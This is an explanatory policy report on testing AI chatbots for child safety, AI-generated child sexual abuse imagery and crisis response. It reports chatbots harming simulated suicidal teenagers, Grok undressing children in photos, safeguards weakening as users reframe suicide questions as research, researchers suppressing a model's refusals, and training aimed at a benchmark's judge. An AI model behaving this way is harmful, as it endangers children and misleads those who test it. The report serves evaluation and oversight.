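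After grading, a test needs two pass marks. The first separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had three AI judges score each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (gravely harmful), and failed any reply with a weighted average of 1.7 or more. They chose the weights and the cut-off to match human graders as closely as possible. In one case, a user wanted to preserve the memories of a chatbot persona called Aria. Two replies explained that no lasting self existed whose memories could be lost, but one also explained how to build a bot that would keep the memories, and it failed with a score of 2.0.

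The second pass mark would set how many unacceptable replies a system may give and still be released. That is a political decision as much as a technical one, and the pledge leaves it open. In the same speech, Guterres called for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", but a common method would still need a pass mark. An overall average would be a poor choice because it can hide a high failure rate in one kind of use. Claude Fable 5, the best model in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test, would have met a 5% limit because it failed only 2.3% of prompts overall, yet it failed 26% of those in which a young person used it as a replacement for a therapist.

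The last step is to repeat the test after an update, because a new model may be less safe for children than the one it replaces. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results*, Herlin's account of KORA's first results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but that two later versions scored lower than GPT-5.2. Scores also fell by about 11 points over three successive releases of xAI's Grok.

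A rule that required retesting only for new models would not cover large changes in behavior caused by new instructions. Khoo and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with different hidden instructions. It refused 4.3% of the unsafe questions when the instructions only described it as a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when they restricted it to helping 12-year-olds with mathematics and told it to answer nothing irrelevant.

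Frequent retesting lets companies tailor their models to the test. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some prompts unpublished to check whether models have merely adapted to the public ones. Arif and colleagues showed that a developer can train directly towards a benchmark. They trained a model on answers that their AI judge had given full marks, and it scored well with that judge. Human graders also preferred its answers to those of a strong rival, so at least part of the improvement was real. A regulator would need hidden questions and some human graders to find out how much of such an improvement is real.

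### What the published tests found

The table gives the main results. Its rows aren't a ranking, because each test used its own questions and definition of failure.

| Test | Ages | What the testers used | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | Children, mostly as 12-year-olds | 299 single questions | 6 models | Refused 4.3% to 97.0%, depending on model and instructions |
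| Jiao and colleagues | 7–17 | 200 single questions | 8 models | 71.5% to 95.0% of responses safe |
| Xing and colleagues | 0–18 | 1,283 single questions | 47 models | Average scores up to 4.61 out of 5 |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 single questions, 100 five-turn scenarios | 13 models | 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5 with no sign of age; above 3.8 with age stated |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Under 18 | 500 single prompts | 7 models | 2.3% to 58.0% of responses unacceptable |
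| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | 106 scenarios, up to 20 exchanges | 18 chatbots | 43.3% failure; 24.9% when told the user was a teenager |

The 2025 results are for models that companies have mostly replaced. Xing and colleagues' scores are also hard to interpret because the paper says in one place that an AI model did the grading and in another that child psychologists did.

Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so their headline figure of 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. In a separate comparison, the failure rate was 19.9% with teenagers who accepted help and 23.7% with those who declined it. Only four of Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' twelve categories involve a child using the AI, and a company that wants to know how its chatbot treats a lonely 12-year-old should look at those. The other eight cover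 the serious danger of people using AI against a child, for instance by impersonating someone the child trusts.

Even with these reservations, the recent tests all found failures in every chatbot tested. The lowest failure rate in Mock and colleagues' test was 7.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 when it had been told that the user was a teenager. Giving the chatbots the user's age and some rules for talking to teenagers cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. It helped much less with diagnosis, where they still failed in 60% of the relevant mental health cases.

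Nearly all of this work tests the bare model through a programming connection, but children use apps that add their own instructions, filters, memory and parental controls. Torney warns in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that testers who leave those out can end up scoring "a version of the product no teen has ever used". Torney runs assessments for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that sets child-safety standards for AI products and tests products against them. Its staff open accounts set to a particular age and hold the conversations themselves. This is more realistic, but a full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results are published.

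An automated test of real apps gave results no better than the model tests. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI played children aged 10 to 12 and 13 to 17 and talked to 11 apps in their default settings. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten took down a child's full name, address and school routine without a warning. KORA also inspected the sign-up pages, settings and privacy policies, which looked better than the conversations, so an overseer who read only a company's documents would probably have missed the worst problems.

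Most of these tests are also in English, although the pledge is for the whole world. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in the other three languages, mostly because smaller models did badly, while the better models held up. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on scenarios written for Chinese teenagers and found harmful answers even from the top-scoring models. Its ethics statement says that a good score does not make a model suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

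None of this work is pre-access testing in the pledge's sense, because the researchers tested systems already released. To test earlier, an outside body would need access to the unreleased product and the power to delay its release. Researchers can also be only partly independent of the companies whose products they test. OpenAI funded part of Arif and colleagues' work through a grant, and one of the models they tested was OpenAI's. That doesn't make the results wrong. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but a regulator then examines the data.

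Outside tests with no legal force can still influence products if companies are interested in the results. KORA reports that Pebble, which builds on other firms' models, switched suppliers after seeing the test results.

### What 3,000 clean conversations would prove

If a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the result suggests that failures are rare but doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe.

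If a share p of all conversations fails, the chance that any one conversation passes is 1 − p, and the chance that 3,000 in a row pass is (1 − p)^3000. Statisticians usually consider such a run implausible if its chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials with no failures.

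Suppose that 20 million children, UNICEF's low estimate for ten countries, each have one conversation a day with this chatbot. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20,000 failures a day. The test can't rule out that number, but it gives no reason to expect it, and the true number could be far lower, even zero. To bring the bound down to 20 failures a day, the company would need about three million clean conversations. An automated test could perhaps run that many, but people could check only a small sample of the grading.

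Published tests are much smaller than this. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o-mini refused all 50 sexual questions in the test by Khoo and colleagues. The paper gives the margin of error as 100% to 100%, because its method resamples the observed answers, which included no failures. By the rule of three, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. KORA's test of apps used 104 conversations per app, so even a perfect result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 3%.

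The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent, which they often aren't. Mock and colleagues ran about 900 conversations per chatbot under each set of instructions, but based them all on 106 scenarios. Testers learn less from nine versions of one story about a teenager and a bottle of pills than from nine different stories. The same problem arises if a company reaches 3,000 conversations by rewording 100 questions.

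No benchmark's test conversations are a fair sample of what children really say, though this is the most important assumption when applying the results to everyday use. Most aren't meant to be, because testers choose risky situations on purpose. Their failure rates are therefore probably much higher than the rate across everyday use, which is mostly homework and looking things up. If one conversation in 100 is risky and the chatbot fails in 5% of those, it fails in one conversation in 2,000 overall. With 20 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 failures.

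Tests with a simulated child can also miss dangers, because real children may raise ones that no tester thought of or describe them in slang that the simulated child never uses. Khoo and colleagues found models answering questions about how many helium balloons a child would need to lift off the ground. Clinicians mostly thought that Mock and colleagues' simulated teenager sounded real, but no actual teenagers checked it. People who judged 100 messages from Arif and colleagues' simulated child found 70 clearly childlike and 26 with minor problems.

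Repeated attempts also raise the risk of an unsafe answer. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving one each time, a child who asks 20 times has about an 18% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. Teenagers test limits, as they did in Khoo and colleagues' classroom logs. Testing separate conversations, however many, also can't measure a bond that a child forms with a chatbot over months.

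Companies could fix part of this problem by sharing anonymised usage data with researchers, as Herlin asks. Testers could then work out how common each risky situation is and weight their results to match. Without that data, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the conversations the testers imagined. Either way, someone would have to keep monitoring the AI after release, as regulators do with medicines.

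### Which systems can a child reach?

Read literally, the pledge's phrase "any system a child can reach" includes search engines as well as general chatbots. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, and that Google's AI features crossed all five of the organisation's "Red Lines" for severe harm. Three-quarters of American teenagers and pre-teens already used AI answers in search results, so a rule that applied only to products made for children would miss much of what they use.

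A narrower rule would cover only systems that children are likely to use. It would exempt an AI tool for tax lawyers, which a child could open but has no reason to. It would still cover ChatGPT, given the survey figures, even though OpenAI said in its 2023 guidance that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13 and that older minors needed a parent's consent. If a written age limit were enough to make a system count as inaccessible to children, companies could avoid testing by adding one to their terms.

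Open-weight models are the hardest case because their developers publish the files and anyone can run a copy. Nobody can check the ages of a downloaded model's users, and anyone with the skill can alter the model. Arif and colleagues altered the open model that was to play the child because it sometimes refused to ask about sensitive subjects. After they suppressed its tendency to refuse, a check of 500 messages found no refusals. A developer could test such a model before publishing it, but the result would not hold for altered copies. The duty to test would have to fall on whoever offers the model to the public as an app.

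### How a company could tell a child from an adult

A company that doesn't want to test its AI for child safety, or wants to treat children differently, has to know which users are children. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. There are four main methods, and the more reliable ones generally require users to give up more privacy.

With self-declaration, the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. This costs almost nothing and the company learns very little about the user, but a nine-year-old can work out which birth year to enter to appear 18. If the site turns a child away, the child can often try again with another date.

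A document check is much harder to fool. The user photographs a passport or identity card, and often takes a selfie to show that it is theirs. But many children and some adults have no photo identity card. Someone also has to handle copies of official documents, and a leak could connect a person's name to very private conversations. An outside service can reduce this risk by checking the document, deleting it and telling the chatbot company only whether the user is over 18.

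Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie without needing to identify the person. The guess can easily be wrong by a few years, so the software can separate most 10-year-olds from most 30-year-olds but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services often add a margin, for example by asking anyone who looks under 25 for a document. Many services admit children at 13, and a similar margin at that age would turn away many teenagers who are entitled to use the service. Accuracy can also differ by sex, skin colour and camera quality. Users have to hand over an image of their face, which is sensitive even if the company promises to delete it.

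The fourth method is to predict age from behaviour, such as vocabulary, subjects and the hours someone is online. Users don't have to do anything, which makes the method attractive for a service with hundreds of millions of them. But the company has to analyse everyone's conversations to find the children, and it has little data in the first few minutes. Predictions will also be unreliable when a parent and child share an account.

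A single accuracy figure for an age check doesn't distinguish between treating a child as an adult and treating an adult as a child. If a hypothetical service had 10 million users, one million of them under 18, and its check was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Nearly a third of the users it classed as minors would be adults, many of whom would then have to show a document to get normal service. The company could make the check stricter to catch more children, but it would also wrongly flag more adults.

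The harm from these mistakes depends on how the company uses the result. An adult mislabeled as a child loses the service if the company uses age assurance to keep children out, but only gets a somewhat more cautious chatbot if the company uses it to switch to a more careful mode. The test results also favor the second use, because models behave more safely when the user is identified as a child. Herlin reports an average gain of 26 points across 32 models, all of which improved.

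Only children whom the system recognises as minors benefit from that gain. In Mock and colleagues' test, the failure rate was 24.9% for a chatbot that had information that the user was a teenager and 43.3% for one that didn't. If age assurance recognised half of the teenagers, and the two groups raised similar problems, the average failure rate would be about 34%. A company that tested only its teenage mode would report the lower figure, even though a 14-year-old who entered a false date of birth would be using the other mode. Overseers should ask for both results and an estimate of how many children use each mode.

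## Preventing AI-made sexual images of children

The pledge's second rule applies to users of all ages, because both adults and classmates make sexual images of children. In the wording Johnson reported, the ban on what companies "allow" their AI to generate covers only their own products, but the duty to "detect, report, and remove" seems to also cover images made with another company's tool and then posted or stored.

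Child sexual abuse material means images or other content that sexually depict a child, including content made by AI. Some AI images show a child who doesn't exist. Others alter a photograph of a real child, and using software to remove the child's clothes is called "nudification". According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), making, possessing or sharing either kind of image is already a crime in the United Kingdom, and offenders use such images to groom and blackmail children.

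### How common the images are

The largest estimate of victims relies on children's own accounts. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries this was 1 child in 25. UNICEF USA traces the number to a survey, so it must have been scaled up from samples. It counts children rather than images, and leaves out any child who never found out about the deepfakes.

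The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, counts files that its analysts have assessed. The IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, up 14% from 2024. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos, up from 13 the year before, with 2,230 of them in the most extreme category under UK law. If both counts use the same definition, videos account for the whole increase, and still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

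The IWF also counts reports that contain AI material, which rose 154% in the same year, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images. The IWF confirmed about 312,000 reports of abuse images of all kinds in 2025, so fewer than 1 in 600 involved realistic AI material. These figures leave out images that analysts never find, such as those that stay on their maker's computer.

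Much bigger numbers come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation to which technology companies send their reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI. But 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data collected for training AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the other 400,000 or so:

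| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse images found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate them from an uploaded file and written prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no written prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
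| Not enough information to tell how AI was involved | 200,000+ |

Only the 7,000 reports clearly concern finished images. NCMEC's headline figure of 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" them seems to add the next two rows. The larger of those rows may include uploads that produced nothing illegal. The total was 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Some of that growth probably reflects companies searching more thoroughly.

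CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the most recent British figures. Children who sought help from a service for under-18s made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. All of these measures except the IWF's count of still images are rising, but none shows how many such images exist.

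### What companies can do, and where it fails

Developers train image generators on huge collections of pictures, and Amazon's reports suggest that abuse images get into them. Before training a model, a developer can search the collection and delete the abuse images it finds, so that the model doesn't learn from a real child's abuse. This should make the model worse at producing such images, but it may still produce them, because image generators are built to make pictures that were not in their training data. Amazon's reports also contained nothing that the police could use to find an offender or a victim.

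Once the model is running, it can refuse a request, but only if it recognises what the user is asking for and, if the user uploads a photograph, that the person in it is a child. A separate program can check the finished image before the user sees it and catch some of the results of requests the model should have refused. That program has to estimate age from appearance, which is as unreliable as face estimation for people close to 18, so a cautious company will block some legal images of adults.

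Image-sharing platforms rely mainly on digital fingerprints, or hashes. Software turns each file into a short code, which the platform compares with a list of codes for known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the picture again. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding it to their list. By the end of 2025, they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Using the list is voluntary, and more than 2,000 companies are registered to send NCMEC reports.

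Digital fingerprints, or hashes, can only detect images that have already been identified, so they miss the new ones that AI generators produce. The British factsheet describes the same limit in a scanner that border officers use, which checks a phone against a police database in about 15 seconds but misses any image not yet in it. Fingerprints are more useful once a fake starts to circulate. NCMEC's Take It Down service gives participating platforms the hashes of images that young people want removed, and it received over 130,000 requests in 2025.

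To find new images, a platform needs a classifier, a program that estimates whether a picture it has never seen shows abuse. This is difficult because nearly all pictures are innocent. Suppose people upload 100 million pictures a day to a platform and 1,000 of them are illegal. A classifier that catches 95% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 950 illegal ones and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, so people would have to check the flagged pictures. A careless check could send the police to a parent who had photographed a baby in the bath.

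In the European Union, scanning private messages also needs a legal basis. Messaging services scanned voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules until the exemption expired in April 2026. *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse* (Tar, 2026) described a draft replacement that would last until April 2028, and the European Parliament adopted its position on the text on 9 July (European Parliament, 2026). Negotiators have not agreed a permanent law, which the Internet Watch Foundation is campaigning for in *IWF Launches Provocative Petition Urging EU to Pass CSAR*. Guterres wants every company to detect these images, but a messaging company that did so in the EU without an exemption could be breaking privacy law.

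American law requires companies to report suspected abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, so a company that doesn't look for it will have less to report. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. More than 10% of the industry's reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked this information, including Amazon's AI division, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and the company behind Character.AI. It said Amazon and xAI had improved in early 2026.

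Companies also rarely tell NCMEC that an image is AI-made. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Labels matter because police use the images to look for children in danger. *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that investigators find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs. They could spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a real one as a fake. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since 2 December, EU law has required even older generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on their output. That should help with mainstream products, but an offender running a private copy of a model has no reason to keep the mark.

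Removal is the last step and often comes too late, because a fake image of a pupil can spread through a school in an afternoon. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images.

### Models that anyone can copy

Refusals and output checks offer little protection with open-weight models, because users can run their copies without them and the company can't take the copies back. Cleaning the training data is the main protection that stays with a copy, though it may not last. Offenders adapt ordinary models to produce abuse images and sell the results, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. The IWF found a web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

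Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating AI-made sexual images of children, or to possess or supply one. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and other sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A website that stores a model made for this purpose for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out, which gives hosts a reason to act on complaints.

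The factsheet says the offence won't criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. Guterres's rule could go further, depending on what it means for a company to "allow" its AI to generate something. If releasing a model that others can easily adapt counts as allowing it, the rule could prohibit publishing any capable image generator. Otherwise, the rule wouldn't cover the tools that are hardest to control. In a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). It is hard to see how a government could do that for copies people have already downloaded.

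### Testing a safeguard without breaking the law

The companies that most need to prove "zero tolerance" for AI-made sexual images of children have no ordinary way to measure it. A company can measure how often its chatbot gives bad advice by trying thousands of conversations and counting the failures. It can't safely test for these images the same way, because each failure would create an illegal image, and the law generally doesn't excuse good intentions. Testers can try the filters on legal images of adults, but success there doesn't prove that the filters would stop images of children.

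The UK's answer is to authorise particular testers. In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, proposed a "technology testing defence" covering child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). He told the House of Lords that it was for "authorised persons" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The Act lets a minister permit organisations to possess an illegal image generator for a proper purpose, such as preventing crime by finding out what the generator can do.

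Parliament left the choice of testers and the conditions of testing to be decided later. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government argues that these should be administrative matters because the conditions are likely to be technical. That makes them easier to update as the models change, but it also means that Parliament approved the defence without knowing who would use it or how they would store and destroy what they made. The defence permits testing but doesn't give testers access to any company's unreleased model.

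The scheme does not seem to be operating yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. In late August the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force, and by early December ministers did not appear to have made the regulations needed to authorise testers.

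### The Grok case

In late 2025, users found that Grok, which is built into the social network X, would undress people in photographs, including children, if asked. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. This is nearly three times the IWF's count for all of 2025, but the IWF's analysts assess each file, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. Most of those people appeared to be women.

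Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but kept the case open. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers and blocked such images in countries where they are illegal. Charging for the tools may discourage some users and make others easier to trace, but it doesn't make the model safer. The UK's data protection regulator began a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

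By mid-October Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include assessing the risk of such content and taking it down quickly. The regulator set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content after X fixed a fault, not directly related to Grok, that had let unverified accounts see pornography in some circumstances. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

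The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". A platform that chooses what goes in its own risk report can leave out its most dangerous feature, and Vergnolle wants the Commission to forbid such omissions.

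The case has led X to change the product, but neither Ofcom nor the Commission has fined the company so far. X acted within days of the British investigation opening, when it was also under heavy public criticism, so it's hard to say how much the threat of a penalty contributed.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), which described the deal in May. Requiring reasonable measures is less strict than the zero Guterres called for, but a regulator can enforce that requirement against a general-purpose product like Grok without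 showing that the company wanted the images.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites may have no office or assets in Europe for a regulator to reach. Blocking them would then depend on the search engines, app stores and internet providers that lead users to them.

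## What a chatbot should do when a child is in distress

The pledge's third rule has two different thresholds. Its title is about never leaving a child "in crisis" alone, but Guterres said the duty begins "when a child shows signs of distress". Distress includes a crisis, such as a child planning suicide, but also the far more common case of a child who is miserable about losing a friend. In either case the system "must stop" and connect the child to "real human support".

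To comply, a company would have to detect that a child is in trouble, decide whether to interrupt the conversation, connect the child to a person, and check on the child afterwards. Doing one of these steps well doesn't guarantee doing the next one well. In tests, some chatbots recognised that a user was suicidal and still gave harmful answers.

### What companies have built so far

The simplest safeguard is a filter that checks single messages for certain words or phrases. The chatbot can then show a crisis hotline number. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots handle suicide and self-harm, all the companies it discusses have at least this kind of filter. In September 2025 OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI expected these models to apply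 its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

Later that month OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reports that software flags a worrying exchange and specially trained staff review it before anyone contacts the parent. OpenAI admitted that it would raise some false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents can't read the conversations by default, and the company promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

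In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it adds alerts about eating disorders and reminders to take a break, and the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta announced parent alerts for its own chatbot in July. Meta also planned emergency response features for teenagers, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

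A hotline message and a parent alert both fall short of what Guterres asked for. The message relies on a frightened child to call the hotline. The alert is sent only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and the parent may be asleep or at work when it arrives. Teenagers can unlink the accounts at any time.

### Recognising a crisis and answering it

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the public versions of companion apps and general chatbots. The researchers work for Singapore's media development authority and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They had an AI model play six people, including a teenage boy and girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person was thinking about suicide in every conversation and had a plan in half of them. A second model checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour,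 such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

Between 77% and 93% of conversations with the companion apps contained five or more harmful marks, depending on the app and the character it played. The worst was a Character.AI character set up as a therapist. Among the general chatbots, the rate was 82.5% for xAI's Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Companion apps referred the person to crisis help far less often than general chatbots (5.4% against 82.9%). When the simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful marks per conversation, compared with 4.2 for general chatbots.

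Grok's results show why detecting risk is not enough. It detected the risk in 85% of conversations, more often than the companion apps did, but its answers were about as harmful as theirs. When the person had a plan, Grok's rate of serious failure rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

Six experts reviewed this test's definitions of harm but not the AI judge's marks, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might have favoured GPT-5.5. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gap between the companion apps and the safest general chatbots.

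Teenagers may also hint at suicide without mentioning it directly. In the SAFE-Teen test, Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, whether or not they were told the user was a teenager. When the subject was self-harm, they failed in nearly 75% of cases even when they were told.

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers used another AI model to examine it. When the reasoning missed the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it noted the risk but left out some of the steps the situation called for, 58% failed. When it noted the risk and included every step, 14% failed. These figures suggest that a company should test both whether its chatbot detects a risk and what it does after detecting one. They don't prove that better planning would prevent most failures, because the cases in which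 a chatbot noticed the risk may have been easier.

In 6% of cases, the chatbot's reasoning mentioned the risk, but the chatbot then skipped or postponed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One chatbot's reasoning included the statement that the user "explicitly said they don't want to tell anyone". A counsellor would keep looking for help that the teenager could accept, even though respecting a refusal is usually good manners.

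Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026, compares ChatGPT's responses before and after OpenAI launched changes to it in August. Testers sent the same prompts both times from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
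|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

On suicide and self-harm alone, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, nearly all replies contained a question, often a check such as whether the child felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. Counsellors use the answers to such questions to judge how urgent the danger is. The reviewers still considered much of the advice clinically sound. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and told her to see a doctor.

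The teen settings may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. But a child who needed a hotline number was less likely to get one after OpenAI launched the settings, even though it had promised stronger protection.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

*AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards get worse over many turns, and that Anthropic has described similar difficulties. A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a user who gradually gets around the model's rules, for example by presenting a question about suicide as research. Training may add to the problem, because companies train models partly on people's ratings and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. The resulting model can end up agreeing with someone who feels hopeless.

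Arif and colleagues found that answers got worse over five turns. Stating the child's age improved the answers overall but did not significantly slow the decline. A teen mode could therefore start with better answers and still get worse at a similar rate.

Length may not be the only cause, because users also push harder as a conversation goes on. In Mock and colleagues' matched conversations, pushback raised failures on substance misuse by 11.9 percentage points when the chatbot had no instructions about teenagers, but by only 4.0 points when it did. Pressure therefore causes at least part of the weakening, and instructions can reduce its effect.

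None of these simulations covers months of use. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was developing tests with longer simulated conversations about mental health.

### Why most alerts could be false

Real crises are so rare that most of a crisis detector's alarms can be false, as with the classifiers that search for abuse images. Suppose that 20 million children use a chatbot in a given week and 0.15% of them, or 30,000, are in crisis. A detector that catches 90% of these children finds 27,000 and misses 3,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 19.97 million, it raises 199,700 false alarms. About one in eight of its 226,700 alerts is then real.

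All four figures are assumptions when applied to children. The 20 million is UNICEF's estimate of how many children had ever used AI, not one chatbot's weekly users. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The true share among children could be higher or lower. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated OpenAI's share as 1.2 million people a week. The detector's two accuracy figures are invented for the example.

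If every alert went to a helpline and each conversation took half an hour, the conversations would take about 113,000 hours a week. If each counsellor spent 25 hours a week in conversations, the helpline would need more than 4,500 counsellors, and about seven-eighths of their time would go to children who were not in crisis. Children who contacted the helpline themselves could have to wait behind those the alerts had referred. A company that sends helplines this many children should probably help pay for the counsellors, but the pledge doesn't mention money.

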